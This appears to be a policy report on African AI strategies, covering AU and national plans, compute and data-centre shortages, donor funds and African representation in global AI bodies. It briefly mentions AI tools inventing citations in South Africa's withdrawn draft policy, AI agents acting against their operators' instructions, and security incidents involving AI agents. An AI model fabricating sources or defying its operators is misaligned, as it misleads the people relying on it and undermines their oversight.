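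Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025. Its priorities, which include health, farming, education and security, are close to the AU's, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*. Kenya has also moved towards AI-specific rules. CIPESA, a digital rights organisation, has commented on draft guidance notes for AI and on how a prospective AI Commissioner would share work with the data protection regulator. It warns that the rules could cover companies but leave government and security agencies without meaningful oversight. In September 2026, the experts Naliaka cites still listed the lack of AI regulation among Kenya's gaps.

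South Africa's government published a draft AI policy, then withdrew it because AI tools used to help write it had made up citations, according to iAfrica.

National AI strategies are soft law, so a citizen who loses a benefit or a loan because of a faulty model can't sue on the basis of the strategy.

### Ambition without money

In *Strategic paradox*, written for the Bennett School at Cambridge, Turobov (2025) analysed 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Early documents made grand claims, including that AI was the "last invention of humanity". Later ones dealt with particular sectors and institutions. Apart from the Continental AI Strategy and a few directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués, with non-binding mandates and overlapping drafts.

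These plans far exceeded what the continent could build. According to AU figures from 2024, about 590 million Africans had no electricity. In Turobov's reading, the AU recognised this gap and used it as a reason to plan early, hoping that a plan would attract money and political support. That is a fair defence of publishing a strategy with no budget, since donors and ministries need something to fund, but it depends on the money arriving. His evidence consists of texts, which show how the AU's aims changed but show little about what governments built.

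He called the strategy's near-term targets the decisive test. By late 2025, signs of coordination were mixed. African and European leaders reaffirmed their support for trustworthy AI at a summit that November, but ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* concluded that Africa still had to develop a unified approach to governing AI. Development Diaries' *AI Is Already Deciding for Africans, But Who Is Protecting Them?* urged the Commission to bring governments together before the 2026 deadline passed unnoticed.

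### Safety and security

The African Union covers AI safety and security in about two pages of its strategy and cites a British government paper for its list of threats from generative AI. The list includes cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse images, synthetic media that damages trust in elections, and failures in critical infrastructure. The AU responds mainly with study and discussion, through an expert group, a centre of excellence, the yearly conference and a review of national cybersecurity. It mentions existential risk as a subject for global debate and proposes nothing for AI agents that act against their operators' instructions.

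Yilma and Wodajo (2026), in *Strategy as governance*, find that recent African AI policy puts considerable emphasis on the opportunities AI offers to address economic and social problems.

The strategy understates the AU's position on autonomous weapons. Turobov found that in 2024 the AU called for a legally binding agreement on them, a firmer position than many governments elsewhere had taken. The AU took this position because warring parties in Libya were using such weapons and the armed group al-Shabaab was using drones to watch AU troops. The strategy mentions autonomous weapons only in passing and does not repeat the call for a treaty.

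### Dependence on foreign companies

An April 2026 article in Just Security objects to the idea at the centre of the AU and national strategies, that AI is a means of development, because "development" can justify both a deal with a foreign company and resistance to that deal. The AU asks foreign partners to speed up AI use in Africa and also warns that foreign AI may undermine sovereignty. Neither statement helps an official decide whether to sign a particular contract.

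The article's best evidence is about workers. Kenyans who label data for AI earn $1.32 to $2 an hour and have petitioned parliament about their working conditions. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly left Kenya and Nigeria in March 2024.

Some criticism of the AU goes too far. The strategy names protection for gig and platform workers as a possible gap in the law, although Just Security calls it silent on labour. Its omission of data labellers and content moderators is a narrower but still serious failing. The article also objects that the AU groups foreign technology companies with governments as "Development Partners", but the strategy's call for action gives the private sector a separate heading and names no companies under development partners. The objection is stronger against Nigeria, where Google, Meta and Microsoft helped prepare the country's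 strategy, which will affect them.

The Just Security article proposes specific duties instead, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers, compulsory mental health care and rules on where companies store African training data. A regulator could check whether a company met the first two. The storage rule conflicts with the AU's advice on localisation and could make the regional data pools harder to build.

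Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, told reporters that digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains", according to iAfrica. She contributed to the AU strategy, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but few of its critics demand total independence either. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* proposes a more practical standard, under which governments choose their dependence deliberately, know what to do if a system fails, and keep the right to inspect it and change suppliers. A ministry can write those terms into a contract, and the AU could easily have recommended them.

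### Rules already in force

Many of the rules that matter in African AI regulation are outside the AI strategies. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, argues that African governments are in several respects acting earlier than many richer governments, through laws on data protection, automated decisions and public purchasing. South Africa explicitly restricts automated decision-making, and Morocco keeps its data protection rules close to Europe's. Akana and King’ori, in *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, add that the data protection authorities of Senegal and Morocco have taken administrative action against facial recognition.

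The Carnegie Endowment's Africa Program built the Africa Technology Policy Tracker with the African Telecommunications Union. Munga (2026) reports in *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative* that it contains 1,034 documents from 54 countries and the AU, dating from 1971 to 2026. Of these, 459 are regulations, 323 are laws and 252 are policies. Researchers sort them into four areas (infrastructure, platforms, innovation and skills) and tag them with 25 more detailed topics.

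This only partly supports Sidney. Ninety percent of the documents concern digital infrastructure and 57 percent concern nothing else, so many of them deal with matters such as broadband coverage and would be of little use to a judge in a case about a biased credit model. But Munga finds that data protection and cybersecurity were among the ten most common infrastructure topics between 2021 and 2025. The tracker counts documents and does not measure whether anyone enforces them.

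Sidney thinks African states are weak at enforcement. He defines power as the ability to make rules bind, and finds that many governments have well-designed rules but lack the market size, purchasing volume or audit capacity to make a foreign supplier obey them. He recommends shared procurement standards and collective bargaining with technology providers, which is close to what Anthony had asked of the AU almost two years earlier. National regulators also need money, and the Kenyan policy brief that Naliaka reports on proposes letting the data protection commissioner's office keep part of the fines and registration fees it collects, so it relies less on the treasury.

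## September 2024 onward: compute, funding and Africa's place in global AI policy

On 21 September 2024, two months after the Accra meeting, African ministers, executives and academics met in New York to discuss how to put plans like the AU's into effect. Their roundtable took place alongside the UN Summit of the Future. According to the World Bank (2024), the 75-minute session was to focus on finding resources to close the digital divide. Anthony, Munga and Appaya reported on it in their undated World Bank blog post, which they probably wrote before the end of 2024, since they refer to the summit as having taken place "in September".

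### Four priorities and a missing letter

The three authors drew four priorities from the discussion:

- Talent: governments need officials who understand AI, and engineers need enough work at home that they don't have to emigrate.
- Infrastructure and institutions: many people still lack basic access to technology, and researchers need permanent centres as well as hardware.
- Data: countries such as Nigeria and Rwanda are building datasets in local languages and digitising government records, and they need to coordinate this work.
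- Coordination: countries with similar problems can learn from one another and move together from using AI to developing it.

The participants were blunter. One said, "We can't regulate what we don't know", and another asked what good compute would do without data. A third said AI safety in Africa might focus less on the most advanced models than it does in the West. Anthony had made a similar argument that April. The paper quotes these anonymous remarks with approval.

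The discussion also covered South Korea's "ABCDE" list of what a country needs for AI: algorithms, a business case, compute and communication, data, and electricity. A participant pointed out that F, for funding, was missing, and Anthony and her co-authors then called for an "ABCDE+F" framework. They also noted that a UN advisory body had proposed a global AI fund, and argued that Africans must have a real part in any such scheme. Funding pays for the other items on the list, though a project with a good business case needs less of it from donors.

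### Anthony's remarks in June 2025

At the Internet Governance Forum on 24 June 2025, Anthony said that Africa has only 0.1 percent of the world's computing capacity and that only 5 percent of its AI talent has the compute it needs. Africans speak about 2,000 of the world's 7,000 languages, but most of these have too little digital text to train a language model well. She worried that a few multinationals would keep setting priorities that suit the people who already benefit most from AI.

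She also thought scarcity had done some good, because developers with few chips had built smaller models that use less computing power and energy. Her example was InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, though the automatic transcript on Digital Watch garbles both names. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes InkubaLM as a compact model for languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. It handles specific tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. A clinic could use such a model to sort messages from patients. It wouldn't replace a large model for writing software, so many African firms will still depend on foreign suppliers.

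Anthony also worried that governments would adopt AI too hastily. She cited projections that AI would add a tenth as much to economic growth in Africa as elsewhere, and said the fear of falling behind could push them to use AI on problems it does not fit. Poverty and gender inequality have political and social causes, and AI is only one tool for dealing with them.

Oluwaseun Adepoju, who runs the innovation organisation Co-Creation Hub Africa, gave the same panel an example of a better fit. A Nigerian state may already have a register for distributing seed to farmers but struggle to see who receives the seed and what they harvest. Using AI to analyse that register would be less exciting to present than a new system but more useful.

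### Where the compute figures come from

The 5 percent figure comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024). Tsado and Lee analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an online network that Lee founded. One percent had graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI, in their offices. Another 4 percent could pay for cloud GPUs, although most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

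The figure covers one network's members, many of whom are probably learners with modest needs. It also counts free access as no access. Munga nevertheless applied it to all of Africa's AI talent in July 2026, as Anthony had done a year earlier.

Anthony gave no source for the 0.1 percent figure, and its origin is unclear. She mentioned the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had just launched. But the number does not appear in the text of the compute chapter of the hub's founding report, UNDP's *AI Hub for Sustainable Development*.

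The higher percentages measure data-centre capacity, which is the electrical power available to servers of every kind, including those that only store bank records. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*, reports an industry estimate of 0.6 percent. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts the share at less than 1 percent, and UNDP's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* puts it at less than 2 percent. All three can be right, since the last two are upper limits. The World Economic Forum adds that Africa's share of GPUs is "far less", which makes 0.1 percent plausible for AI chips, though it is not a measurement that a government should plan around.

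A shortage of local chips matters most to people who want to train a model or keep sensitive data in their own country, since anybody else can, in principle, use a computer abroad. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) shows that paying for one is often difficult. Cloud companies usually require an international bank card, but credit card ownership in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 4.2 percent in 2021, and few of these companies accept the mobile money that most people use instead. They also charge in dollars, so a fall in the naira or the cedi immediately raises the price in local currency. Getting a large cloud company to accept mobile money would cost far less than building a data centre and would help many of the people in Tsado and Lee's 95 percent.

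### New data centres and their electricity

An analyst quoted in Okonji's *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (2026) put Africa's live data-centre capacity at roughly 500 to 600 megawatts in the spring of 2026. CIO Africa's *Inside Africa’s Push to Bring the AI Era Home* lists a Johannesburg campus designed for 80 megawatts and a Nairobi campus with a target of 22.5 megawatts. Together they would add nearly a fifth to that total, though not all of the new capacity would be for AI.

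The largest AI project under way in Africa belongs to Cassava Technologies, an African company that works with the American chipmaker Nvidia. ICTworks' *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* dates the launch of its South African "AI factory", a data centre built for AI, to March 2026 and puts the investment at $720 million. CIO Africa reports a first delivery of about 3,000 GPUs, and Cassava plans 12,000 across several countries. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center notes that Meta alone deployed roughly 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. Even 12,000 GPUs would not let Africa compete in training the largest models, but they could serve many universities and start-ups.

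Electricity limits how many such sites can run. Manouan and colleagues warn that planned blackouts, old transmission lines and expensive diesel back-up make large AI sites hard to sustain in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Kenya has an advantage because its geothermal power is available day and night. Consultancy.africa's *Infrastructure and investment gap a major hurdle to Africa’s AI revolution* describes Microsoft as already building its $1 billion geothermal-powered centre there. In December 2025, however, the World Economic Forum described the project's timeline as still evolving, so the centre should not yet count as existing capacity.

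Private investors have favoured data centres over the AI companies that might use them. Launch Base Africa's *The 90% Collapse* (2026) counted at least 28 African AI start-ups that raised money in 2025, with the largest listed round at $12.5 million. It found that by June 2026 lending and infrastructure investment were busier than ever but bypassed AI almost entirely. Data centres can earn rent from banks and phone companies while they wait for AI customers, a fallback that a start-up training models in Hausa lacks.

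### Aid after USAID

By the time of the forum, Anthony said, US foreign assistance had been "effectively shuttered", and other governments and philanthropies were cutting back too. USAID, whose AI plan she had led, closed, and its funding ended. *AI for Development* (2025), a review by Britain's foreign and development ministry (FCDO), reports that USAID had agreed to help fund a new computing project with the Gates Foundation. It had also paid for some of the early-stage AI projects that other donors were now considering expanding.

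Anthony wanted more than a return to the old system. She argued that donors working separately had achieved far less than the sum of their projects. For example, one might pay for a dataset and another for training, while nobody paid for the computers needed to use either. She also objected that much of the money had gone into bringing recipient countries AI made elsewhere.

She saw more promise in pooled or coordinated funds, and named three: the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, launched at Bletchley Park in 2023; Current AI, launched at the Paris summit in early 2025; and the AI Hub. But she warned that these funds can also complicate work for governments and practitioners. A small ministry that once reported to three donors may now also have to follow three coalitions, each with its own priorities.

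Anthony offered three tests for funding, based on interviews and consultations at Carnegie. The funding should be non-extractive, so that most of the value stays where the work is done. It should eventually be able to support itself. And it should use each funder's strengths and allow for how much risk each will accept.

The moderator was short of time, and Anthony explained the tests in a few sentences. She said Carnegie would publish the research soon, but it does not seem to have done so. Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025), a newsletter about its Africa work sent three months later, does not mention a study. Her short account at the forum therefore seems to be the only record of the findings.

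### The Funders Collaborative against her three tests

The Funders Collaborative includes Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the Gates Foundation, Germany's development agency and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). It mainly helps its members coordinate. The AI4D Collaborative's website lists joint funding after sharing information and resolving overlaps. FCDO reports an £8 million joint investment with the Gates Foundation in a hub for African languages. The $10 million reported in Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* is probably the same commitment in dollars.

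The evidence of activity is better for AI4D, a related British and Canadian programme. Its budget of £63.6 million over five years is separate from the Collaborative's. It issued 34 grants in its first year. FCDO's review attributes 12 university laboratories in 11 African countries to the programme, but also lists those in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established".

AI4D does fairly well at avoiding extraction. African public universities host the laboratories, and Britain allotted 86 percent of its first-year budget to research and dissemination, a heading that includes some outside consultants. It is harder to judge whether the sharing of data is extractive. A laboratory in Kumasi, Ghana, recorded Ghanaian accents and published the recordings for speech recognition developers. FCDO counted 513 downloads of the laboratory's datasets, but a download may come from a Ghanaian student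 or from a company that will sell the finished product back to Ghana.

There is little sign yet that the work can support itself. FCDO presents a €1.03 million grant from the French embassy to the same laboratory as evidence of success. The grant shows that other people value the work, but it also replaces one donor with another. A year is too short to call this a failure. Adepoju's organisation gives its own projects at least a year to prove they are safe and useful before it discusses sales, because commercial pressure leads developers to compromise on safety. But the laboratories will need another source of income by March 2029, when the programme ends.

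The test about risk matters in decisions about computing power. Tsado and Lee found that donors tend to prefer cloud credits (prepaid time on American companies' computers) because these seem less risky than buying hardware. Most African developers who speak publicly about the choice want GPUs installed in Africa. Credits often run out within months, and Africans may have to wait for newer chips until American users have finished with them. Tsado and Lee estimate that $1 million spent on local GPUs would help 50 percent more start-ups than the same sum in credits, provide twice the daily use, and last at least five years instead of two.

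The estimate may overstate the advantage of local hardware. The article's cloud example, $5,000 a month for five hours a day on one older GPU, comes to about $33 an hour, and another of its examples implies about $17. An Indian official on Anthony's panel said India offers its developers subsidized GPUs for about a dollar an hour. If cloud time can be that cheap, the advantage of owning the chips shrinks. Under Anthony's third test, a foundation that can tolerate a failure might buy the hardware, and a more cautious ministry might pay for training and electricity.

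FCDO has since stopped measuring whether AI4D brings funders together. That makes it harder to find out whether the Collaborative reduces the duplication Anthony complained about.

### The $60 billion fund announced in Kigali

At the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025, African governments declared that they would set up a much larger fund of their own, the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with public, private and philanthropic money (Khoza, 2025, *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*). They also endorsed an Africa AI Council, with members from government and business, according to KBC's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*.

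The council was meant to oversee the fund. ICTworks reports that Smart Africa, the alliance of African governments, established the council in November 2025. Two months later, its structure and authority were still unclear, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

Munga wrote in late July 2026 that the fund had "yet to take off", and there is no sign that it has paid for anything. ICTworks credits it with 12,000 GPUs, but the World Economic Forum attributes that number to Cassava's plan. The Forum's attribution is more likely to be right, given what Munga reports. Anthony's tests can't be applied to the fund because there are no contracts to examine. Even if governments raised the whole $60 billion, it would be less than Africa's annual shortfall in infrastructure finance, which the African Development Bank puts at $68 billion to $100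 billion.

The bank and UNDP announced another scheme in Nairobi in February 2026. They aim to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 and create 40 million jobs, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). iAfrica reports that the East African Community also plans a regional fund. If all three go ahead, a ministry will have more places to apply for funding but will also face more of the complications Anthony described.

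### Learning from other poorer countries

Sharma and Munga want African countries to work more closely with India, Brazil and others that face similar limits. Their article, in which Anthony had no part, makes three proposals timed for India's AI summit in February 2026: build on national programmes that already work, set up temporary working groups that must produce something usable, and arrange finance for shared infrastructure.

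Their main example is India, where the government pays for access to about 18,000 GPUs that private companies own and run. (The official on Anthony's panel had put the number near 35,000.) Start-ups and researchers get a subsidy of up to 40 percent, or the full cost if they build a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. In return, companies that benefit give the government a stake of roughly 2 to 4 percent. The state therefore decides who gets the chips without buying them. Few African governments could afford this alone, so Sharma and Munga suggest that several pool their money. South Africa already lets researchers from neighbouring countries use its national computing centre.

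They also describe a possible way to reconcile open data with community control. More than 30 institutions supply data to LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model. The institutions generally keep ownership of their data and license it for particular uses, such as training and testing. An African project could copy those terms, though a licence helps only if someone can detect a breach and afford to pursue it.

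Technology from a partner in the Global South can also be poorly suited to local conditions. Brazil taught African farmers methods from its own savannah that in some places exhausted the soil and strained water supplies, until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. Similarly, an AI model from India could misread a Kenyan cow as easily as a model from the United States could. Sharma and Munga acknowledge this risk and add that countries that bring no money of their own may become more dependent.

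### Seats on global bodies

One participant at the New York roundtable said inclusion "goes beyond simply being invited to join the conversation". By 2026, Africans had better access to global AI bodies. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, launched its AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, as co-chair. Its 40 members include an AU commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Munga calls this the largest group of policymakers from any region. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, also with 40 members, includes three research partners of the AI4D programme, according to IDRC (2026).

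African priorities would widen the agenda of these bodies. Munga wants the commission to treat electricity and internet access as conditions for AI, since only 53 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have power and only 36 percent of Africans use the internet. She also asks it to help raise money, support uses of AI that create work for young people, and set standards. Her list of harms includes state surveillance and the exploitation of data workers, which Anthony emphasised in 2024, as well as harms from advanced systems, such as recent security incidents involving AI agents.

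One objection is that seats change little without compute or money, and Munga's evidence supports it. The new commission builds on an earlier one for broadband, which made more than 70 recommendations in 15 years but missed its target of getting everyone online. The new commission has no power to make Microsoft build a data centre or a donor pay for one, and it covers the same subject as several other UN bodies.

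Some changes, however, need agreement more than money. African members could press for safety tests in African languages, or for public reports on how much of the promised computing time companies and donors have delivered. Munga sees the large number of companies on the commission as a chance to raise private investment. African ministers could also use its meetings to ask these possible investors for specific amounts and dates.
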